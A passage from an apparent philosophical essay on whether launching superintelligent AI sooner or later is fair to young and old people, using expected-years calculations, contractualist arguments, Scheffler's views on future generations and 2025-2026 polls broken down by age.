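People start from different levels of risk. With the catastrophe included, the 20-year-old's chance of dying within a year would be about 10% and the 80-year-old's about 14%. If fairness required equal total risk, new dangers should fall mainly on the young, who have little risk already. Hammitt and Treich explain that standard cost-benefit analysis leans this way because it puts a higher value on protecting someone who already faces a high risk. Few people who defend equal chances of death would want to expose 20-year-olds to more danger for that reason.

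Chances of death can also become less equal when everyone becomes safer. Waiting five years would lower the chance of dying in the catastrophe from 10% for both people to 8% for the younger person and 6% for the 80-year-old. The 80-year-old's chance falls further because about a quarter of people that age would die of something else first. Someone who cared only about equal chances would have to prefer 10% for both. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

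The chance of death also doesn't measure how much a person would lose by dying. Equal chances can show that the people who impose a risk respect everyone equally, but not that everyone has the same amount to lose.

### Expected years lost

Expected years lost measure the size of the loss, and they show a larger burden on the 20-year-old. But trying to equalise them would lead to terrible policies. It would mean either limiting the 20-year-old's risk to 1.6%, to match the 80-year-old's expected loss of 0.9 years, or raising the 80-year-old's risk to 64%, to match the 20-year-old's expected loss.

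Equalizing expected years lost would also put more risk on people who already have shorter life expectancies. A 20-year-old American Indian or Alaska Native man has about 19 fewer years left on average than an Asian woman of the same age, so he would have to bear 38% more risk than she does. People with serious illnesses would have to bear still more. Expected years lost help identify who has the most at stake, but equalizing them is a bad goal.

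They also count only the risk of death, not the possible benefits of accepting it. People deciding whether to have an operation consider what it might cure as well as the chance that it will kill them.

### Overall prospects

Once we include the gains, the two people look almost equal again. Launching now instead of never would add about 1,200 expected years to the 20-year-old's life and 1,250 to the 80-year-old's, giving each 1,260 expected years ahead. On this measure, both would benefit greatly from taking the shared risk.

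But the equality depends on a medical forecast. If success added only 20 years of life, launching now would add 12 expected years for the 20-year-old and 17 for the 80-year-old. If it added none, the 20-year-old would lose 6.0 expected years and the 80-year-old 0.9. A large enough promised gain can also make almost any danger look fair. For example, at a 90% risk of extinction, launching would still add about 80 expected years for the 20-year-old and 130 for the 80-year-old.

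Equality in remaining years also leaves out the years each person has already lived. An ex ante egalitarian who counted only future years would favor launching now over waiting, because waiting gives the 20-year-old about 330 more expected years than the 80-year-old.

### Total lifespan

We can measure fairness over whole lives by also counting the years people have already lived. Bidadanure calls this approach complete lives egalitarianism and describes it as the dominant view of equality through time. It explains why many people think a death at 20 is unfair in a way that a death at 80 is not.

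If developers launch now, the 80-year-old's expected total lifespan is 60 years longer than the 20-year-old's. If they wait five years, it is about 270 years shorter. The two are equal after a wait of about one year, when both can expect to live to roughly 1,290. This equality hardly makes the policy fairer, because it results from nearly one in twenty 80-year-olds dying during that year. The totals would become equal after about a year even if waiting did nothing to make AI safer.

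Never launching would also leave the two people nearly equal, with a gap of just ten years, but only by denying both a much longer life. Bidadanure raises a different objection, that the complete-lives view can't explain why some inequalities between age groups are unjust. Two people's lives could be equal overall even in a society that treated everyone badly in old age.

Total lifespan is the best of these measures for judging who has had a fair share of life, but a policy that equalized it could still be bad. An ex ante egalitarian would do better to use the chance of death to check that decision-makers respect everyone, and total lifespan to check how much they are asking of each person. By the second check, a 10% risk today is a greater burden on the 20-year-old, who might die having lived only a quarter as long as the 80-year-old already has.

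### Does everyone take a turn at each age?

Many policies treat people differently by age without seeming unfair. Young workers pay for old people's pensions and expect younger workers to pay for theirs. The philosopher Norman Daniels built a theory of fairness, the prudential lifespan account, on this idea. It considers how someone would divide a fixed amount of health care over their whole life if they didn't know how old they were now. They might sensibly use more of it to reach old age than to extend it. A health service that did the same would refuse some treatments to old people but treat everyone the same over a lifetime. Daniels (1983) writes that an age criterion "operates within a life and not between lives", which makes it unlike a rule based on race or sex.

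A defender of equal chances could answer the complaint that AI risk burdens the young by arguing that everyone passes through every age. If so, perhaps it doesn't matter that people at one age have more to lose than people at another.

Differences in harm between ages even out over a lifetime when the danger recurs. If polluted air harms 80-year-olds more than 20-year-olds, today's 20-year-old will face the greater harm in sixty years, and today's 80-year-old faced the smaller harm sixty years ago. But in the models, superintelligence is launched only once, so today's 80-year-old did not face the risk at 20, in the 1960s, and today's 20-year-old will not face it again at 80. The 20-year-old will never reach 80 if the launch kills everyone, and if it succeeds, being 80 will no longer mean being close to death.

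*Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health* (2009) explains that Daniels separates fairness between age groups from fairness between birth cohorts, which are groups of people born at about the same time. Age groups can receive unequal benefits because people move from one to the next. Nobody changes birth cohort, so Daniels thinks each cohort should receive roughly the same ratio of benefits to contributions. Choosing a launch date is a matter of fairness between cohorts, since a date that is best for people born in 2006 may be very bad for people born in 1946, and no later stage of life will make up for it.

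The theory also depends on people having lives of similar length. In *Ageing and terminal illness*, Davies reports Hugh Lazenby's objection that Daniels must assume everyone will live to the same age. That assumption is a tolerable simplification when planning hospitals in a rich country, where most people reach old age, but it is useless for a catastrophe that would kill some people at age one and others at a hundred.

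We could keep the idea of choosing without knowing one's age but drop the idea that everyone lives through every age. The person choosing might then turn out to be anyone now alive. At the world's present death rate of 0.76% a year, launching now would give them 1,260 expected years and waiting would give them about 1,245, so they would slightly prefer to launch now. But these figures average over everyone, and we can't tell from an average whether the policy is fair to the people who do worst under it.

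### Comparing people's complaints one at a time

Contractualists object to averaging for this reason. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they hold that an action is right only if we could justify it to everyone it affects. They compare the strongest complaint any one person has against each policy and pick the policy whose strongest complaint is weakest. They don't add complaints together, so no number of cured headaches could justify letting one person die.

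It isn't obvious how to apply this when nobody knows who will suffer. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the problem with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child's life, but the virus would still permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of no protection at all, so about 1,000 children would die.

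An ex post contractualist considers the complaints people will have after the outcome is known. The second vaccine will almost certainly fail to save some child from the virus, and that child's complaint will be stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so the ex post contractualist chooses the first vaccine. Frick, an ex ante contractualist, discounts each complaint according to how likely the harm is. A 0.1% chance of death gives a child a weaker complaint than the certainty of a paralysed leg, so Frick chooses the second vaccine.

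Frick supports this by imagining that only one child, Ann, needs a vaccine. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The first vaccine gives her 8 and the second gives her an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same reasoning applies to each of the other children. Aaron James and other philosophers add that the ex post version seems to forbid ordinary activities such as flying and building bridges, since these will almost certainly kill someone.

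#### Launch now or in five years

Ex ante contractualism looks well suited to the timing of AI, because people of different ages have opposite complaints. The 20-year-old can complain about an early launch at a 10% risk, and the 80-year-old can complain about waiting five years to lower the risk to 8%. The strength of each complaint is the number of expected years of life that person would lose.

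An immediate launch gives both people 0.9 × 1,400, or 1,260, expected years. If developers wait, the 20-year-old will live through almost all of the five years and has a 99.6% chance of reaching the launch. The 80-year-old will live through 4.4 of the five years on average and has a 74.3% chance of reaching it. Their expected remaining years are then:

- 20-year-old: 5.0 + 0.996 × 0.92 × 1,400 ≈ 1,288
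- 80-year-old: 4.4 + 0.743 × 0.92 × 1,400 ≈ 961

The 20-year-old gains about 28 years from waiting, while the 80-year-old loses about 300. The 80-year-old has by far the stronger complaint, so ex ante contractualism favors launching now.

Suppose that only years before age 90 count, and that a successful launch guarantees reaching 90. Launching now gives the 20-year-old 0.9 × 70, or 63.0, expected years and the 80-year-old 0.9 × 10, or 9.0. Waiting gives them 64.5 and 7.8. The 20-year-old's complaint against launching now (1.5 years lost) is now slightly stronger than the 80-year-old's complaint against waiting (1.2 years lost), so the same theory favors waiting.

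| Years that count | 20-year-old's gain from waiting | 80-year-old's loss from waiting | Choice with the weaker complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | 300 | Launch now |
| Up to age 90 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Wait |
| Up to age 100 | 1.7 | 3.4 | Launch now |

The result changes because an age limit gives the two people different stakes. Waiting lowers the 80-year-old's chance of reaching a successful launch from 90% to 68% and raises the 20-year-old's from 90% to nearly 92%. When success is worth 1,400 years to both, the larger change in probability determines the result. If neither can live past 90, success today is worth at most ten years to the 80-year-old and seventy to the 20-year-old.

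The complaints are equal when the limit is about 92, so a small change in the limit reverses the answer. We therefore can't use ex ante contractualism to settle the timing until we decide how much very long lives are worth. People who disagree about that will disagree about the launch date even if they agree about fairness.

#### One person against everyone else

Refusing to add complaints together has an alarming result here. Suppose a launch today would have a 49% chance of killing everyone, but one week's work would make it perfectly safe. One patient will die during that week. Waiting would deprive this patient of a 51% chance of 1,400 more years, or 714 expected years. Launching today would give everyone else a 49% chance of losing the same 1,400 years, or 686 expected years. The patient has the strongest individual complaint, so an ex ante contractualist would have to launch today.

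Almost nobody could accept that. A contractualist could avoid it by adding up complaints of similar strength, so that billions of complaints worth 686 years each would outweigh one worth 714. But then the number of people on each side would also matter in the choice between launching now and waiting five years, and far more people are close to 20 than to 80.

#### Complaints that depend on what we know

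Rüger's main objection is that ex ante contractualism gives too much weight to ignorance. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes. We must let the villain either shoot at one box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but leave each hostage with a fairly minor disfigurement. If we can see that Zeta is in the first box, both kinds of contractualist would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being the one who dies. On a scale where full health is 10 and disfigurement is 9.5, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if we let the one person die and 9.52 if we save that person. The ex ante contractualist must therefore let one person die, merely because nobody can see who it is.

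Old people are in a similar position. About 26 of every 100 people aged 80 will die within five years, but nobody knows which 26, so each of the 100 has a complaint against waiting worth 300 expected years. If a blood test could identify the 26, each of them would have a complaint worth nearly 1,260. The test wouldn't change how many people die or which people die, but on Frick's view it would make the case against waiting about four times as strong.

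*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers a different version, which discounts complaints by the objective risk instead of by the risk estimated from what decision-makers know. This version is hard to apply to AI because the way developers built a finished system may already determine whether it would kill everyone, and the 10% may reflect only their ignorance. In that case, everyone has either an overwhelming complaint against launching it or almost none, and nobody can tell which.

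### Would it be better to kill people at random?

The reader who tested Bostrom's model with a launch certain to kill 97% of people made an argument that also applies at lower risks. Under a shared risk of 10%, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that everyone survives and lives another 1,400 years on average. Suppose instead that superintelligence were certain to kill a random tenth of humanity, about 820 million people, and give the rest the same long lives. Each person would still have a 90% chance of surviving and 1,260 expected years. The two cases are therefore equally good in a model that counts only the expected years of people alive today.

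The reader argued that the shared risk is worse than the lottery. About 7.4 billion people would survive the lottery and could have children and carry on with what people value, while extinction would end all of that. So if we care even slightly about future generations, we should prefer the lottery, and if the lottery is unacceptable, so is the shared risk. The reader also suggested drawing whole groups of families and friends together, to address the worry that a lottery would separate people from those they love.

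Bostrom replied that a lottery would equalise people's chances but produce "radically uneven ex post outcomes", and that some egalitarians care about outcomes as well as chances. For example, one 20-year-old would die at 20 and another would live to about 1,420.

Adler shows which theories can take this difference into account. Two people, Raj and Sadie, each have a 50% chance of surviving. In one case they live or die together, in another their fates are independent, and in a third exactly one of them survives. Utilitarians and both kinds of prioritarian described earlier score all three cases the same because they consider each person's chances separately. Another view scores each possible outcome by the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. On that view, a shared fate scores 85, independent fates 83, and opposite fates 81.

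So one can coherently prefer a shared risk to a lottery with the same odds. But other concerns favor the lottery. Hammitt and Treich discuss catastrophe aversion, a preference for avoiding events that kill many people at once, and no event could kill more people at once than extinction. Anyone who prefers the shared risk for its equality has to decide how much that equality is worth compared with humanity's survival. Bostrom's reply gives a reason to distinguish the two cases, but no reason to think it outweighs the reader's own reasons.

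The lottery is surely horrifying partly because someone deliberately kills 820 million people. A developer who launches a risky system doesn't intend anyone's death, so we can't assume that our reaction to the lottery applies to the launch. But the lottery shows that equal chances are not enough to make a policy fair. It gives everyone the same chance of death and greatly raises everyone's expected lifespan, yet most people would still reject it. Ex ante contractualists have particular trouble explaining why, because before the draw nobody has a complaint against it as strong as the complaint against never launching.

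#### Unequal lifespans after extinction

Extinction would leave no survivors, which may be why a shared risk seems so equal. But people would still have had lives of very unequal length. An 80-year-old would have had four times as much life as a 20-year-old, and 80 times as much as a one-year-old. Bostrom's point about uneven outcomes is therefore much stronger for people of the same age than for people of different ages.

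How unequal extinction would be depends on how we measure inequality. Hammitt and Treich describe two measures economists use. The Atkinson index responds to proportional differences, and the Kolm-Pollak index responds to absolute ones. If the catastrophe happens, our two people will have lived 20 and 80 years. If the launch succeeds, they will live to about 1,420 and 1,480 on average. The absolute gap is 60 years either way, but the older person's life is 300% longer than the younger person's if the catastrophe happens and only about 4% longer if the launch succeeds. The proportional measure fits most people's judgement better, since 60 years seem to matter far more to someone who has had only 20.

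People who compare outcomes in this way also have to decide whether to include people who have already died. Adler thinks leaving them out is ethically questionable. If we include them, a successful launch would create the greatest inequality in history, between people who live for 1,400 years and everyone who died before the cure. That would be a poor reason to refuse a cure, so even a committed egalitarian has to care about more than equality.

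### What fairness can ask for

With most dangers, we can give extra protection to the people who would otherwise bear too much of the burden. An employer can move a pregnant worker away from a harmful chemical, and a city can filter the water in its most polluted district. We can't give a 20-year-old extra protection from extinction, because anything that lowers one person's chance of dying in the catastrophe lowers everyone's. But we can still be fair or unfair in deciding how high the risk is, when it comes, what the old receive while they wait, and who agrees to it.

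Reducing the risk without delaying AI is the easiest demand to justify. Cutting a 10% risk to 8% today would give both people 28 more expected years, so neither would have a reason to object. If money or extra staff can make AI safer without slowing it down, the conflict between young and old is not a reason to withhold them.

A limit on the risk also has to cover repeated launches. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns that if developers treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, humanity would probably be extinct after a few dozen releases. Repeated releases would also endanger younger people more. With one release a year for twenty years, each carrying a 2% risk, the 20-year-old would have about a 33% chance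 of dying in a catastrophe and the 80-year-old about 17%, because the 80-year-old would probably die of something else before most of the releases.

Delay is harder to justify to everyone. Even if a five-year wait removed the risk entirely, the 80-year-old would have only about 1,045 expected years, against 1,260 from launching now at a 10% risk, so no improvement in safety could make the wait worthwhile for them. Supporters of a long delay should admit that they are asking many old people to give up their best chance of a longer life for the sake of others.

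Early access to new medicine could offset part of that loss. Suppose less advanced AI helped develop treatments that halved old people's death rates during the wait, and that the oldest people received them first. The 80-year-old's chance of living five years would rise from 74% to 86%, and the expected loss from waiting would fall from about 300 years to 145. The treatments would have to cut old people's death rates by more than 90% to eliminate the loss. It would be reasonable to ask younger people, who gain from the delay, to help pay for such treatments.

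#### Consent

Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to jump a gap in an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first, while AI companies have not asked the billions of people whose lives they may be risking.

Doctors need each patient's consent, but Häggström doesn't think this rule can apply to a technology that affects everyone. If every person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, and much of the progress that has made people richer would have been impossible. He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks more specifically for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

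A majority vote would give developers much more authority than they have now, but it wouldn't guarantee a fair result. If everyone voted to maximize their own expected years of life, the majority would choose to wait five years rather than launch now, because most people alive are under about 50 and would gain from waiting. Each of them would gain no more than about 30 years, while an 80-year-old would lose 300. Since votes aren't weighted by how much each person has at stake, old people could reasonably ask for something in return for losing, such as first access to treatment.

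Children would have no vote, though they have the most years to lose. About 30% of the world's people are under 18. If they have 67 years left on average and adults have 37, children would account for more than 40% of the years of life lost to extinction. They also have the most to gain from waiting. A five-year-old is so unlikely to die in the next five years that waiting would add about 32 years to their life expectancy.

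Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is least convincing for children. Parents can consent to a dangerous operation for a child who would soon die without it. But a healthy five-year-old has no such urgent need, and no good surgeon would operate now at a 10% risk of death if the child could safely wait for a better method. Parents could vote on their children's behalf, perhaps with an extra vote for each child, but many of them would also be thinking about their own parents, who may die during a five-year delay.

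## Do older people in fact want faster AI?

In American polls from 2025 and 2026, people over 65 are no keener on faster AI than people under 30, and in some polls they are more worried about it. Support would rise with age if people cared only about their own remaining years and believed that successful AI would extend them. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date is today for the 80-year-old and 23 years away for the 20-year-old.

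### Speed, regulation and pausing

The table compares the youngest and oldest adults in several polls. In May, YouGov (2026) asked Americans about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers 3,488 adults polled in June. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two survey rounds of about 1,300 adults each, and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers 1,128 adult citizens. The question about urgency comes from a Fox News poll of voters.

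| Share of Americans who | Date | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say AI development is moving too fast | May 2026 | 64% | 79% |
| Are more concerned than excited about AI | June 2026 | 55% | 59% |
| Are more excited than concerned about AI | June 2026 | 11% | 4% |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July 2026 | 74% | 70% |
| Say regulating AI is urgent | 2026 | 69% | 84% |
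| Expect AI to be good for medical research | February–March 2026 | 43% | 63% |
| Pick AI as one of the likeliest causes of human extinction | August 2025 | 21% | 11% |

Only 2% of all adults told YouGov that AI was moving too slowly. Even if all of them had been over 65, they would have been only about a tenth of that age group. A larger poll, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found almost no difference by age. Between 61% and 65% of each age group said that AI was advancing too quickly.

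The results on regulation are mixed. The four-point gap in the Annenberg Public Policy Center figures could easily be due to chance, since only 213 people under 30 and 289 over 65 took part. In the spring, the older group was three points ahead. The gap in the Fox News poll is larger, and 88% of the oldest voters in that poll put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 66% of the youngest.

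The largest academic study also found that support for regulation rises with age. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. Compared with people aged 18 to 34, those aged 35 to 49 scored 0.18 points higher, those aged 50 to 64 scored 0.45 higher, and those aged 65 and over scored 0.60 higher.

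These numbers compare people who are alike in other ways, such as country, education, income and how risky they think AI is. They measure whether people agree that AI needs rules, not whether they want slower AI. A person could want both strict rules and rapid progress, so the study is only indirect evidence against the prediction.

Other pollsters have asked directly about pausing or slowing down. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, reports that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to a rapid effort to stay ahead of countries like China. Both figures combine all ages. *The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, also a campaigning group, describes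 voters of all ages as wanting advanced AI to be under human control and possible to stop.

### Less fear of extinction, more hope for medicine

Two rows of the table do fit the prediction. Older people were about half as likely as young people to pick AI as a likely cause of extinction, and much more likely to expect it to help medical research. An earlier YouGov poll likewise found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity. In the 2025 poll, 55% of people over 65 thought AI had already been good for healthcare, compared with 34% of people under 30.

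Older Americans are no more eager than the young for AI to advance quickly, even though they more often believe that it is unlikely to kill everyone and likely to improve medicine. Someone with those beliefs has good reason to want AI soon, especially at 80, but older people may not expect the benefits to reach them. In February, 17% of people over 65 told the Pew Research Center that AI would be good for them personally over the next 20 years, and 29% were unsure. Among people aged 30 to 49, 26% expected it to be good for them and 17% were unsure.

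The polls are a weak test of the prediction, though, because most of the questions concern AI as people now know it. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of chatbots, fake videos or lost jobs rather than a machine that could cure ageing. The polls also group together everyone aged 65 and over, but in the model a 70-year-old would still gain from waiting two years. Only people in their mid-seventies and older should therefore want an immediate launch, and most Americans over 65 are younger than that.

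Young people's opinions have also changed much faster than their stakes. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, according to the Pew Research Center, but an average 20-year-old had about as many years to lose in 2021 as in 2026. Jobs are a likelier explanation, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Gallup (2026) also found that young adults had become more skeptical than other people over the past year. The polls don't show that people over 65 are more relaxed about speed either, even though most of them have retired and have no job to lose.

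None of these questions measures what risk of death people would accept for a much longer life. A better test would have people of different ages choose between two launch dates, each with a stated risk of extinction and chance of life extension. Researchers could vary the numbers and see whether 80-year-olds answer differently from 20-year-olds.

### Do people want a very long life?

Bostrom doesn't expect people's stated wishes to follow their narrow self-interest. He says people may disagree about how dangerous AI is or how good life after it would be, misunderstand their own interests, give the answer that sounds most respectable, or care about other people.

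Some older people may not want a much longer life. In 2013, Pew asked about 2,000 Americans whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, and 56% said no while 38% said yes. If an 80-year-old doesn't want to live to 120, the chance of living to 1,400 gives them no reason to want faster AI.

But people's wishes may change as death gets closer, and the hospital patients over 80 in Tsevat's study were reluctant to give up even a month of life. Someone can think at 50 that 90 years will be plenty and still want another year when they reach 90. The 2013 question was also about a distant possibility. People might be much more tempted by a treatment that had already made a neighbour healthier.

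### Grandchildren and grandparents

An old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild. Bostrom replies that a young person might also accept an earlier launch for the sake of a grandparent, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel. Friendship doesn't clearly favor an earlier or a later launch, because many of an old person's friends have died and a very young person hasn't yet made many. Giving extra weight to old people's wishes because they are worse off also gives some extra weight to the grandchildren they care about, but Bostrom thinks this favors a later launch only slightly.

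Concern for family cancels out when everyone's wishes are added together, if each person has equally many relatives who care equally about them. It then increases the weight of everyone's interests by the same proportion, so the best date for the whole group stays the same. But it can still change what each individual wants.

The earlier example compared launching now at a 10% risk with launching in five years at an 8% risk. With 1,400 years at stake, the 80-year-old loses about 300 expected years by waiting, and the 20-year-old gains about 28. A grandmother of 80 who cared about each 20-year-old grandchild's years as much as her own would prefer to wait only if she had at least eleven grandchildren. A 20-year-old who cared about one such grandparent's years only a tenth as much as their own would prefer to launch now.

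The result is very different if only years before age 90 count. By waiting, the 80-year-old then loses 1.2 years and the 20-year-old gains 1.5, so a single grandchild is enough to make the grandmother prefer to wait. The grandchild would also prefer to wait, even if they cared about her years as much as their own. Concern for family therefore makes old people cautious mainly if they expect AI to bring ordinary lifespans rather than immortality or near-immortality. Most poll respondents may expect ordinary lifespans.

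Concern for future generations, which Häggström faults Bostrom for leaving out, doesn't cancel in this way, because people not yet born can't care about us in return. A defender of the model might say that people would choose the long life if they thought clearly about what they want. Häggström calls this a kind of paternalism. He accepts some paternalism, but not a version that takes a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people radical life extension.

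### Scheffler on the people who come after us

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on humanity continuing after we die. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after we die, not the survival of a soul. If he is right, even an old person might have reason to fear extinction.

Scheffler asks each reader to imagine living to a normal old age, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He also borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile, as in the case one of Bostrom's critics imagined. He expects that in either situation most people would be deeply distressed and would lose interest in much of what they do. A scientist, for example, would have little reason to start looking for a cancer cure that might take fifty years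 to find. Scheffler thinks even art and ordinary pleasures might seem hollow.

We know that everyone now alive will die, and most of us still find our lives worthwhile. Scheffler argues that the news that nobody would come after us would be much harder to live with. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

If he is right, an old person would lose far more from extinction than the years they have left. Suppose the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old each value humanity's survival as much as 60 more years of their own life. With a 10% risk today, the 80-year-old would then stand to lose the equivalent of 6.9 years instead of 0.9, and the 20-year-old 12.0 instead of 6.0. The 20-year-old would still have more to lose, but less than twice as much.

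This concern could also change when an old person wants AI to be launched, because they can want humanity to survive a launch they will not live to see. Launching in five years instead of now makes extinction two percentage points less likely. If success would bring 1,400-year lives, the 80-year-old would prefer to wait only if they valued humanity's survival at least as highly as about 15,000 years of their own life. If success would add only 20 years, the threshold would be about 190 years. If AI brought no life extension, they would prefer to wait even if they didn't care about the future. Concern for humanity is therefore most likely to change the minds of old people who doubt that AI will greatly extend their lives.

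Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf reply to Scheffler in the same book. Frankfurt argues that some things, such as music and friendship, would still be worth having if humanity were about to end. Wolf points out that humanity will end eventually, and that few of us think this makes our lives pointless. It is not obvious that a near end should make our activities worthless if a distant one doesn't.

A sudden AI catastrophe also differs from Scheffler's cases, in which people know that the end is coming. If AI killed everyone without warning, nobody would have time to despair, but despair is only part of the loss. A woman who has spent forty years building up a school wants it to go on teaching children, not merely to die believing that it will. Extinction would defeat that wish even if she never saw it coming.

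### How much extra risk would people accept to save a year?

In an online exchange with Matthew Barnett, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that most people, unlike him, don't regard death as very bad if it follows a reasonably long and healthy life. He thinks they care more about their children growing up, and about humanity lasting for at least several more generations, than about defeating ageing.

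Greenblatt therefore guesses that ordinary values would support accepting about 0.1 percentage points of extra existential risk to get powerful AI a year sooner. By this estimate, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than that. About 0.7% of people die each year, so counting every death equally and ignoring the future would justify accepting several times as much risk.

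His own figure is also 0.1%, but for a different reason. He worries that war, a pandemic or worse government might make AI more dangerous during a long delay. If the only harm from waiting were that people died in the meantime, he would accept just 0.002% a year, largely because he gives great weight to the long-term future.

Barnett thought ordinary values were closer to 1%. Like Bostrom, he judged people's values by what societies pay for, and he noted that societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt replied that they also spend very little on research into ageing. Barnett answered that much ordinary medical research helps old people even if nobody calls it anti-ageing research, and Greenblatt partly conceded the point. A third participant thought no government would knowingly accept 0.1%, and guessed 0.01%.

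The next table shows how long each figure would justify waiting if the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year.

| Extra risk accepted to save a year | Source of the figure | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Barnett's guess about ordinary values | 7 years | 10% |
| 0.1% | Greenblatt's guess about ordinary values | 28 years | 1% |
| 0.01% | Third participant's guess about society | 50 years | 0.1% |
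| 0.002% | Greenblatt's own view if deaths are the only cost | 66 years | 0.02% |

The longer waits depend on safety work continuing at the same pace for decades, which is doubtful. But even 28 years is longer than the 20-year-old's best delay of 23 years. A person with the values Greenblatt describes would be more patient than a young person who cared only about themselves.

Those values are also far from an old person's self-interest. At a 20% risk, waiting a year lowers the 80-year-old's chance of living to see a successful launch by about 3.7 percentage points, because they might die of ordinary causes first. To avoid the wait, an 80-year-old who cared only about their own years would accept up to that much extra risk, which is 37 times Greenblatt's figure.

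All these figures are guesses that nobody in the exchange tested by asking the public. Greenblatt also guessed that people would say preventing the deaths of children and younger adults was five to ten times as important as letting people live to 130. That ratio is at least close to the result of the survey in which respondents valued saving one 20-year-old as much as saving seven 60-year-olds.

Barnett expects attitudes to change once effective treatments for ageing exist. He predicts that most people would pay high prices for them and that voters would support subsidies. Older people's lack of enthusiasm for faster AI in 2026 may therefore stem partly from not having seen a treatment that works.
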